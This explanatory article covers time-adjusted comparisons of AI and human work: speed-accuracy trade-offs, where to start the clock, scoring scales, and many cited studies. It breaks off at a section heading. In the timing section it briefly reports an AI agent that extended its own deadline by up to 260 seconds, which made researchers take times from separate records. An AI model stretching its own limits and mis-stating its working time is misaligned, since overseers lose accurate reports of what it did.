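# Comparing AI and Human Task Performance with Time-Adjusted Metrics

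## What a time-adjusted comparison measures

A time-adjusted metric combines the quality of a piece of work and the time it took into a single number, such as accuracy per minute or quality points per hour. Researchers use these metrics to compare AI systems with people, and people who use AI with people who don't. One side is often faster while the other does better work, and a single number seems to show which performed better overall.

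In a hypothetical case, a person answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and spends 30 minutes on each. An AI system answers 60% correctly and spends 2 minutes on each.

| | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Time per question | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Accuracy per minute | 3 points | 30 points |
| Time for 100 questions | 50 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Wrong answers in 100 | 10 | 40 |

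The person is more accurate, but the AI system is faster. Dividing accuracy by time puts the AI system ahead ten to one. A more general way to get the same result is to divide the number of correct answers by all the time spent, including time spent on wrong ones. The person gives 1.8 correct answers an hour and the AI system gives 18.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 30 doesn't show that the AI system gives four times as many wrong answers per hundred questions. A system that answered 6% of the questions correctly at 12 seconds each would also score 30.

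The idea is much older than AI. Typing tests report a net speed, which is words per minute with a deduction for errors, and reading tests count the words a child reads aloud correctly in a minute. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* describes similar tests of mental speed, in which people do simple tasks and try to give as many correct responses as possible in a set time.

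### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Most workers can choose to go faster and make more mistakes or slow down and make fewer, which is called the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its first demonstration in decision-making to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by how long each had taken and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy.

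The usual explanation is that the worker collects unreliable pieces of evidence and decides when to stop. In a simple model, a worker takes one or more one-minute looks at a question with two possible answers. Each look independently indicates the right answer 70% of the time, and the worker goes with the majority. One look gives 70% accuracy, three give 78% and five give 84%. A more able worker, whose looks are right 80% of the time, gets 80%, 90% and 94% with the same numbers of looks.

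Judged on results alone, the weaker worker can look better. If the weaker worker takes five looks and the stronger takes one, the weaker is more accurate, 84% to 80%. If the stronger takes three looks and the weaker takes one, the weaker has the higher accuracy per minute, 70 points to 30. So a gap between two workers can come from ability, from the trade-off each chose, or from both, and combining speed and accuracy into one figure doesn't by itself show which.

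*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to separate ability from caution. It fits a model with one parameter for how fast evidence builds up, which reflects ability and how clear the evidence is, and another for how much evidence the person demands before answering, which reflects caution. Its simulations used forty decisions per participant, each taking about a second. Forty questions at 30 minutes each would take one person 20 hours, so the method is hard to apply to the kind of work on which people want to compare AI with humans. The other method is to set several deadlines and measure accuracy at each, since an average taken at one pace is, in Heitz's phrase, "only a snapshot of performance".

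A snapshot of speed and accuracy is sometimes enough to rank two performers. In the Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?*, Stephan Lewandowsky gives an example with three people. Amy averages 422 milliseconds at 88% accuracy, Rich 467 milliseconds at 95%, and George 517 milliseconds at 95%. Rich beats George because he is just as accurate and faster. Amy is faster than Rich but less accurate, so ranking them depends on how much speed is worth relative to accuracy. In the invented case, the AI system is likewise faster and less accurate than the person, but the gap between them is much larger.

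Whether speed and accuracy change in the same direction is a rough clue to whether a difference in performance reflects a trade-off between them. Vandierendonck (2021) points out in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* that people usually become slower and less accurate when a task gets harder. In a trade-off, one improves as the other gets worse. A worker who is both faster and more accurate than another on the same task therefore has some advantage that a choice of pace can't explain.

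Rankings can also be unreliable when people work at different speeds. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, argue that a test always measures ability at a given speed. Some people's performance drops more than others' when they hurry, so test-takers may rank differently at a slow pace than at a fast one. They conclude that results from people who worked at different speeds are in principle not comparable unless we know how each person's performance changes with speed.

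AI systems face the same trade-off, but the tester often controls it by capping how much computing the system may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied that cap, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance had already levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a system can check its own work, for instance by running code. Token counts don't directly measure time, because a system can use its tokens on one long attempt or on several attempts at once. Running several at once can improve accuracy with very little added waiting, which a single person can't do.

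The 3 and the 30 depend partly on how long the person and the AI system worked. Suppose the person had worked under a 10-minute limit and scored 70%, and the tester had let the AI system run for 20 minutes, in which it scored 80%. Accuracy per minute would then be 7 for the person and 4 for the AI system. The person would now be ahead, although neither's ability would have changed.

### AI alone, or people with AI

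Two different kinds of study can end in the claim that AI is faster, and readers often take one for the other.

In a head-to-head comparison, an AI system working alone and people working without AI do the same tasks. Researchers measure the AI system's time from instruction to finished output and compare it with people's working time. In an assisted-work trial, some people do the tasks with AI and others do them without it, and researchers measure people's time in both groups. The AI system's running time matters in these trials only if someone has to wait for it.

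A model's speed advantage over a person can be much larger than the speedup that person gets from using the model. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* gives figures for both in rewriting leaflets about jaw disorders. A model produced a text in under 10 seconds, while a clinician writing alone took 18.5 minutes, so the model was more than 100 times faster. A clinician who reviewed the model's draft and brought it up to the accuracy of the clinician-only texts took 5.1 minutes, which was 3.6 times faster than writing alone and saved 72% of the time. Both ratios are correct, but only the second is useful for planning hospital staffing.

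Some comparisons involve no trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, fourteen models chose the right specialty for a patient 59.8% of the time and took 30 seconds a case on average, compared with 49.1% and 43 seconds for nurses. The models' averages were better on both measures, so comparing them with the nurses' averages doesn't require a time-adjusted metric. Comparing a single model with the nurses may require one, because the slowest model took 154 seconds a case.

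"People's minutes" can mean either elapsed time or the combined time of everyone involved. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, timed experts at 33.6 minutes a case and the fastest of their models, all since superseded, at 0.71 minutes. The experts worked as a panel, with a median of seven members. If all seven sat through the discussion, a case took nearly four hours of expert time, and the ratio is about 330 to 1 rather than 47 to 1. A bigger obstacle to dividing quality by time here is that the experts' decisions were the standard for scoring the models, so the experts have no accuracy score of their own.

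Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, studied both questions using the same 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) finished 88.3% faster than people, or about eight times as fast, but their work was worse and included made-up data. Among the people, those who used AI for particular steps in their usual workflow were 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time verifying and debugging. The people chose their own tools, so the last two figures are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give. Still, they are a warning that AI can work much faster than people on its own and yet slow down those who rely on it most.

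Some assisted-work studies compare two AI systems rather than work with and without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran one such pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used one of two AI models to make a program run faster, and each had "eight hours of active human time". The time limit applies to the person's hours, which is the right measure when the question is how much the person gains.

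### Three purposes for one number

A time-adjusted figure can be used to measure ability, to predict how much labour AI will save, or to decide whether a person or an AI should do a task. These uses require different numbers more often than one would expect. In July, METR (2026) published a survey of ten metrics that summarise how an AI agent performs as spending on it rises. The metrics measure different things, and half of them compare the agent with a person.

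Someone measuring ability wants to hold the test-taker's choice of pace constant or remove its effect. Researchers have long disagreed about whether speed is part of ability. One early theorist held that if two people solve the same problems, the faster one is more intelligent. But speed became a regular part of intelligence testing mainly with the group tests of the 1910s, and *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* attributes this more to efficient testing than to theory.

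METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses human working time as a proxy for task difficulty. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The measure doesn't include how long the AI system itself takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

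For that reason, a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI will save eight hours of work. Further reasons, according to METR, are that its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they are tidier than most paid work, and that the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone already in the job. Predicting saved labour requires knowing how long the person takes with and without AI to produce work of a quality the employer would accept, including the time spent checking the output. In the invented case, AI saves 28 minutes a question only if somebody can use its answers without checking or correcting them, even though 40% are wrong.

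Choosing who should do a task requires knowing what a correct answer is worth, which neither accuracy nor time measures. METR's survey makes this explicit with a function *U(s, x)*, the value of getting score *s* at expenditure *x*. Any single number that combines score and expenditure relies on such a function, whether stated or not. Suppose, in the invented case, that a correct answer is worth 60 minutes of work, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a minute of either's time counts equally, which disfavors the AI system. The person's answer is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 30 = 24 minutes on average and the AI system's is worth 0.6 × 60 − 2 = 34, so the AI system should do the task. If a correct answer is worth three hours, the person's answer is worth 132 minutes and the AI system's 106, so the person should do it. The better choice changes even though accuracy per minute stays at 3 percentage points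 for the person and 30 for the AI system.

A recent experiment shows how a figure can be sound for one purpose but misleading for another. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles and measured how many objects they placed correctly per minute. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI assistant, which was always right, to reveal where an object belonged.

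The score is a good record of what people got done in the middle phase, but it was a biased guide to their ability. When the researchers used it to predict performance in the final phase, they overestimated people who had asked the assistant for help by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated those who hadn't by 0.15. People chose whether to ask, so this doesn't prove that the help held them back, but an employer who judged unaided skill by the assisted score would have overrated the people who used the assistant.

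The combined score also doesn't show where the groups differed. In the final phase their accuracy was about the same, but the group that had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while the group that had never had help took 92. A reader needs the separate accuracy and time figures to tell whether the first group had become careless or just slow.

It is best to follow a certain order when making or judging a time-adjusted comparison. The first step is to time the AI and the human on the same task and score their work on a scale that still makes sense when divided by time. The next is to choose among the several formulas psychologists have developed, and to decide when correct answers per minute is enough. The time people spend checking and repairing AI output is then added. The last steps are to repeat the comparison at more than one time budget and to average the results over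 tasks and workers, either of which can change the answer. Knowing these steps makes it much easier to read published studies and to see the limits of what any one figure can show.

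## Timing people and AI systems on the same task

In the invented case, the person takes 30 minutes a question and the AI system takes 2. Suppose the person spends 5 of those 30 minutes working out how to submit an answer, and someone spends 3 minutes writing the AI system's instructions before its clock starts. Excluding the 5 minutes and including the 3 gives 25 minutes for the person and 5 for the AI system. Accuracy per minute is then 3.6 points for the person and 12 for the AI system, so changing only what is timed cuts the AI system's lead from ten to one to about three to one.

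### Where the clock starts and stops

The choice of when to start the clock matters most on short tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR collected the human times behind its time horizon. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. An AI system reads a page almost at once, so part of its lead on such tasks can come from faster reading. For tasks that take only seconds, the researchers used a web app that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer, because their usual setup could have added tens of seconds.

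Whether to count reading time depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who assigns unfamiliar tasks should count it, because they pay for that time. Someone measuring the difficulty of the task itself can leave it out, as long as they do so for both people and AI systems.

Waiting time should be recorded separately from active time. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five AI agents each worked between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours on the draft of a research paper, and in one run usage limits added up to 6.3 hours of waiting. A test of ability should leave out those waits, just as most people would leave out a worker's lunch break, but the waits still delay whoever needs the draft. The timing should also not depend on the worker's own account. In three runs the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds, so the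 researchers took all times from separate records.

The time a task takes can mean the time from start to finish, the time a person has to pay attention, or the time a machine runs. *DealsFlow* (2026) reports all three for an AI system that assesses start-ups for venture capital investors. Analysts working by hand took 44.7 minutes per application. With the system, the machine ran for 6.1 minutes and an analyst then worked for 18.9, for a total of 25.0 minutes. The system therefore saved 57.8% of the analyst's time but only 44.1% of the elapsed time. The first figure matters to an investment firm if its analysts can do something else while the machine runs, and the second if they just wait. The test involved only 20 applications and two analysts, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the gap between the two percentages, because they're based on different measures of time.

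The AI's running time and the user's working time differ more when the AI works unattended. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer screened 1,131 records in 1,176 minutes of active time. GPT-5.4 screened the same records in 12 conversations over about 75 minutes, roughly 16 times as fast. The user spent an estimated 12 to 24 minutes on those conversations and about 5 more combining the results, so the speedup measured in human working time is between 41 and 69 times. A repeat run under nominally identical conditions took 59 minutes, so even a carefully timed AI run needs repeating. None of these ratios reflects how well the reviewer or the AI screened the records.

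### Timing people

Timing people as they work is expensive, so many researchers use cheaper methods, and some reconstruct the time from logs. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, used the edit history of the documents that people produced and treated any gap longer than an hour as a break. This method counts a 50-minute lunch as work and misses any reading done before the first edit.

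Such a reconstruction can depend more on its assumptions than on the log. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimated human effort from the messages people had sent to AI coding agents. When the agent's reply was missing from the log, the estimate relied on a guess about how long the person spent reading. Raising that guess from zero to five minutes a message increased the total from 20 hours to 36.

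Self-reports are even easier to collect, and OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, relies on times that its experts reported for their own work. But people can badly misjudge their own time. In early 2025, METR found that software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Experts can instead estimate how long a task should take, but their estimates depend on what kind of worker they have in mind.

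METR mostly timed people directly. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable attempt. For most of the longer tasks, they hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of experience. These contractors had relevant skills but no prior knowledge of the particular project. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and the researchers recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's employees did the tasks that take seconds.

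A few of the human times are limits that the researchers set in advance. On a group of machine learning research tasks, the researchers gave people eight hours to get the best score they could and recorded the task length as eight hours.

Only successful attempts counted towards the other times. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures partly because many seemed to have little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, and the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or quit a hard task and move on to one that paid better. But excluding failures makes hard tasks look shorter, because someone who would have needed ten hours and quit after six is left out of the average. METR (2026) notes that treating such an attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the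 measured times.

The choice of average also shortens the task lengths. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, its length is 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. METR estimates the difference at about 25% across its tasks.

The contractors' lack of background knowledge pushes the times in the other direction, and by much more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code that its maintainers had also fixed. Maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept the fix unchanged.

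| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers, and on two of the problems their work was also worse. An AI agent that fixed Issue 1 in 5 minutes would be 16 times as fast as the contractor but no faster than the maintainer. Four problems are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but a gap this large can affect a study's results more than any other timing decision. The AI models tested are now old. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would have predicted, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly.

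Even measured human times can later be revised. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the human times for 26 of the existing ones.

### Timing an AI system

A published AI time may come from a calculation instead of a stopwatch. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes times for AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks such as building a financial model or a board presentation. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, the AI agent works alone with the files it receives. It has no internet access and nobody to ask, and it can take up to 500 turns. The time per task is:

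*output tokens ÷ output speed + tool time*

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about 139,000 output tokens per task for Claude Fable 5, a speed of about 91 tokens a second, and 3.1 minutes of tool time, which is the time spent running code and other programs. At that speed, generating the tokens takes about 25.5 minutes. Adding the tool time gives 28.6 minutes, close to the published figure of about 28.5.

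In June 2026 the same method gave about 23 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 for GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Tools took about 12% of the time, so a model's time depends mostly on how much it writes and how fast. Newer models have overtaken all of these models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

The calculation leaves out the time a person spends preparing the files, writing the instructions and checking the result. It also uses a typical speed from separate tests, so it doesn't give the length of any actual run. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, that speed figure changed on 3 November 2026 to include the wait before the model's first token. An agent that waits two seconds at the start of each of 50 turns spends 100 seconds waiting, so times from before and after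 the change aren't strictly comparable.

A model's speed depends heavily on things unrelated to the quality of its work, such as the hardware it runs on and the number of users sharing that hardware. If the provider's servers ran Fable 5 at half the speed, generating the same 139,000 tokens would take 51 minutes and the whole task would take 54. Some providers also store a model's numbers less precisely to make it run faster, which can affect quality too.

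Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) gave a time of about 20 minutes per task on 18 June for GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Six days later the firm's figure was 16.3 minutes. A different estimate of the typical speed would be enough to cause this change. METR doesn't publish its agents' completion times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

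The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, changes both the time and the score. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium, high and xhigh all lay on the frontier of score against time, meaning that no other model it tested scored higher in less time. Each higher setting scored better but took longer, so a single time for GPT-5.5 would leave out this tradeoff. But extra tokens don't guarantee better work. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 146,000 tokens per task, more than Fable 5, and finished about 720 rating points behind it.

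Running copies of a model in parallel reduces elapsed time but not machine time. At 23 minutes each, the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks would take one copy of Opus 4.8 about 35 hours. With 91 copies, they would finish when the slowest task did, but the total machine time would still be about 35 hours. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model it tests and says they could in theory finish in about a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because runs need restarting and people have to review suspicious results.

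AI minutes and human minutes are different resources because a company can buy a thousand AI minutes and use them all at once, while a person has only so many hours of attention in a day. AI minutes also have no standard price. At launch, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of an AA-Briefcase task at more than $31 for Fable 5 and about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fable 5 took 28.5 minutes a task, so it cost about $65 an hour. Adding human and AI minutes shows how long a job takes when one follows the other, but the sum means little as a measure of cost unless each kind of minute has a price.

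Longer machine time can even be presented as an advantage. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) used the AI company Perplexity's own data to compare its agent, Computer, with its conversational assistant, Search, in cases where the same user had sent both nearly identical opening requests. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues count the longer time in Computer's favor because it shows how much work the user handed over, whereas a lower time is better on AA-Briefcase. Both readings are reasonable, but the 26 minutes doesn't measure speed or quality, and a slower server would increase it.

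Yang and colleagues also report that Computer cut completion time from 269 minutes to 36. The 269 minutes is an estimate, since nobody timed people doing the work. Yang explains in an essay with the same title that the researchers listed the actions the agent had taken beyond searching, estimated how long an experienced person would need for each, and assumed 10 minutes of human oversight. The 36 minutes matches the 26 minutes of machine work plus those 10. Elapsed time fell by a factor of about 7, and the time a person spends on the task would fall by a factor of about 27.

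The direction of the result is fairly safe, since oversight could take 24 times as long as assumed before the time advantage disappeared, but the size is much less certain. The researchers interviewed 25 users, whose estimates of the gain ranged from 5 to 300 times. Yang advises reading the figures as rough orders of magnitude. The comparison is with people who already had an AI search tool, and it covers early adopters in the three months after launch.

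### Matching the conditions

Accurate times for people and AI systems don't help much if the two worked under different rules. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, and compared its scores with those of the original contestants.

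The contestants had five hours for three problems. They could submit up to 50 attempts at each, saw partial results after every submission, and kept their best result on each part. GPT-5.5 gave one response per run, at a medium reasoning setting and with no feedback. But the problems and published solutions to them predate the model's training cutoff, so it may have seen the answers.

The average contestant scored between 37 and 38 out of 100 on every problem. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 on one of them and 25 on another. Suppose the response scoring 25 took five minutes, and a contestant spent a third of the five hours on the problem and scored 38. The AI system would get 5 points a minute and the contestant 0.38. That 13-to-1 ratio would compare a first draft with the best of up to 50 attempts, and nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored with the contestants' time and feedback. Alarifi and Alam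 say their comparison is not head-to-head. The "speed" in their title refers to how fast the finished programs run, not how long GPT-5.5 took to write them.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models under similar conditions. Both were asked to build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. Two people attempted each of seven tasks. They could question the same simulated client as the AI model, worked in the same development environment and were scored in the same way. The people had a soft limit of four hours and the AI model had three. The AI model's time included waiting for responses from the provider's servers but not setting up the computing environment or the final scoring. When slow servers held up a build, the researchers reran it with more time.

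On average, people scored higher on four of the tasks and the AI model scored higher on three. People averaged 0.99 on the invoice task, compared with 0.72 for the AI model. On making slides, people averaged 0.54 and the AI model 0.70.

The people were allowed to use Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, a coding assistant, while the AI scores came from Opus 4.8 working alone. The comparison therefore can't show what people achieve without AI. The AI scores are also averages over three successful builds, whereas every human attempt counted. Dividing the scores by four hours and three hours would be wrong, because those are time limits. Someone who finished the invoice task in 90 minutes would have worked at well over twice the rate calculated that way.

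### Faster work and more valuable work

AI can increase the speed of a person's work much more than its value. METR asked 349 technical workers about both in a survey published in May 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median answers to three questions about gains in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

This is probably partly because people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand and that the researcher would not have built without AI. All this work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the gain in speed is threefold. But if the dashboards are worth only as much to the project as 20 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 60 hours of analysis,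 a 1.5-fold gain in value.

The speedup figure depends on which tasks the respondent has in mind. If the researcher thinks only of the analysis, which was worth doing anyway, the time falls from 40 hours to 30, a speedup of 1.33 times. METR suspects that respondents often think of everything they now do with AI, which gives a larger figure.

The threefold gain and the gains in value should not be taken as measurements. METR recruited respondents largely through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Two of the questions about value were supposed to produce equivalent answers but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

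The difference between speed and value also affects timed trials. Fixing the list of tasks before anyone gets access to AI keeps the dashboards from inflating the result, but the trial will then miss any valuable work that people could take on only because they had AI.

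## Scoring quality so that it can be divided by time

Suppose someone writes a report alone in 60 minutes and gets a grade of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone using AI writes one in 40 minutes and gets a 3. The assisted report gets more points per minute, 0.075 against 0.067. But even the worst report gets a point on this scale. Subtracting 1 from both grades, so that the worst report gets nothing, makes the two rates equal. If a report graded 2 is also useless to whoever asked for it, it makes sense to subtract 2, and then the unaided report has the higher rate.

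| Grade treated as worthless | Unaided, 60 minutes | Assisted, 40 minutes | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 ÷ 60 = 0.067 | 3 ÷ 40 = 0.075 | Assisted |
| 1 | 3 ÷ 60 = 0.050 | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.050 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 ÷ 60 = 0.033 | 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025 | Unaided |

Every row uses the same reports and times. A grader who had labelled the same five levels 0 to 4 would have found the tie without subtracting anything.

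### Why the zero matters

Dividing a score by time treats a 4 as twice as much as a 2. This is correct for counts, since four correct answers are twice as many as two and zero means none. A grade usually shows only that one piece of work is better than another. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) makes this point about experts' risk ratings in radiotherapy: "ordinal inputs do not by themselves justify ratio statements".

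It is easy to check whether the zero matters in a particular comparison. Let *q₀* and *t₀* be the grade and time without AI, *q₁* and *t₁* the grade and time with it, and *z* the grade at which work becomes worthless. The two rates are equal when

*z = (q₁t₀ − q₀t₁) ÷ (t₀ − t₁)*

In the example, this grade is (180 − 160) ÷ 20 = 1. When the assisted work is faster but worse, it has the higher rate if the grade for worthless work is below this value, and the unaided work has the higher rate if that grade is above it. When the assisted work is both faster and better, it has the higher rate for any zero below the two grades, though the choice of zero still affects the size of the gap. Even the right zero doesn't make the steps between grades equal in value, since going from 2 to 3 may be worth much more to a client than going from 4 to 5.

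A rubric that starts at 0 can still give points to useless work. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), raters gave mathematics problems 0 to 2 points on each of four criteria: accuracy and solvability, clarity, cognitive demand, and novelty. Under this rubric, a problem that nobody could solve might still earn 6 of the 8 points from the other three criteria. If an unsolvable problem is useless, its total score should be zero.

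Standardised scores are even less suited to division by time. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) measures performance from a zero point set at the average of a control group of less educated participants, which works well for comparing groups. But someone who scored half a standard deviation below that average after 10 minutes would get −0.05 per minute, while someone who took 20 minutes to reach the same score would get −0.025, so the slower person would appear to have done better.

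Percentage gains in quality also depend on where the scale's zero is, even before dividing by time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that an AI agent improved the accuracy of IT administrators by 48% on average and by more than 200% on one task. A 200% gain could mean going from 10 points to 30 or from 30 to 90. The tasks also used different scoring scales, which makes the average hard to interpret.

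### What "per minute" means for each score

| Score | What zero means | What "per minute" means |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | No correct answers | Correct answers per minute, if the time is per question |
| Pass or fail | Nothing reached the threshold | Acceptable pieces of work per minute |
| Rubric points | Depends on the rubric | Points per minute, whatever a point is worth |
| Win rate against an expert | Judges never preferred the work | Wins per minute against that particular expert |

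The share of correct answers has to be divided by the time per question. Someone who gets 90% right on a 10-question test in 300 minutes works at the same pace as someone who gets 90% right on a 20-question test in 600 minutes, but dividing 90 by the total time makes the second person look half as fast. Dividing the number of correct answers by the total time avoids this problem. Some professional work has right answers to count. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing debt-collection cases and found that AI increased both their accuracy and efficiency.

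However, the number of tasks given can limit a count. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) compared professional and student programmers by bugs fixed per hour, using the time allowed rather than the time taken. The professionals had 45 minutes to fix six bugs and the students had 40 minutes to fix four, so the highest possible speeds were 8 and 6 bugs per hour.

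The choice of a pass mark affects a productivity measure much as the choice of zero does. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) paid professional translators $10 for completing six short translations satisfactorily, with a grade of at least 2 out of 7, plus a $2 bonus for each one graded 6 or higher. The main measure of productivity was earnings per minute. Money has a true zero, and the pay scheme makes the value of each grade explicit. Under this scheme, a translation graded 5.9 earned no more than one graded 2.

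Merali found that access to an AI model cut the average time per translation from 601 seconds to 414 and raised the average grade from 4.51 to 4.71, though the difference in grades could be due to chance. Earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The reported average of $1.18 a minute is hard to reconcile with the pay scheme. A translator who won every bonus would make $22 for six translations, or about 53 cents a minute at the assisted pace. The calculation may have credited the full $10 base pay to each translation, in which case the bonus would be a small part of the total and earnings per minute would mostly measure speed.

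A later study with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports time and quality separately for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People saved more time with more powerful models, but the quality of their finished work didn't depend on the model they used. A combined score would still have risen with model power, and a reader could easily have mistaken the increase for better work.

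Win rates don't require a rubric. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* describes two ways to grade legal work, checking whether a memo mentions certain points or asking an expert which of two memos they prefer. GDPval's win rates come from the second method. A narrow loss and a heavy one both count as zero, so a system that always comes a close second has a win rate per minute of zero, however fast it works. The rate also falls if the researchers hire better experts for the system to compete against.

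Researchers can also ask workers whether AI made them more productive, but many of these questions don't let them report a loss. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that someone who disagrees that a tool improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down.

### Guessing and the last few percentage points

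On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right. A random guesser on four-option questions scores about 25%, and at five seconds a question that comes to 300 percentage points per minute. The standard correction moves the zero to the score expected from guessing:

*corrected share = (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)*

The guesser's corrected score is zero at any speed. In the invented example from the start, the person scores 90% in 30 minutes and the AI system scores 60% in 2 minutes. If the questions have four options, the corrected scores are 87% and 47%, and the AI system's accuracy per minute falls from 10 times the person's to about 8 times. With two options, the corrected scores are 80% and 20%, and the AI system's accuracy per minute is less than 4 times the person's. If the questions require a written answer, guessing would almost never succeed,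 so the original ratio stands.

The correction assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random from all the options. Someone who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time and keep some credit, which is reasonable because they knew something. A tempting wrong option can push a score below chance and make it negative, and dividing a negative score by time makes slower work look better. The correction is most useful when one side guesses and the other leaves blanks, because without it the side that guesses gains points by chance.

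Accuracy per minute can understate an improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 95% to 99% correct adds only about 4% to the number of correct answers, even though it cuts wrong answers from 5 per hundred to 1. Going from 45% to 49% adds about 9%, while wrong answers fall only from 55 per hundred to 51.

The difference matters most when a job needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a job has 20 steps of one minute each, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the job. Then 36% of jobs succeed at 95% accuracy per step, and 82% succeed at 99%. Correct steps per hour barely change, from 57 to 59.4, but correct jobs per hour more than double, from 1.1 to 2.5. At 45% or 49% accuracy, almost no jobs succeed. But if each question stands alone and every wrong answer does the same harm, four more correct answers per hundred are worth the same whether accuracy starts at 45% or 95%.

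### Two trials with law students

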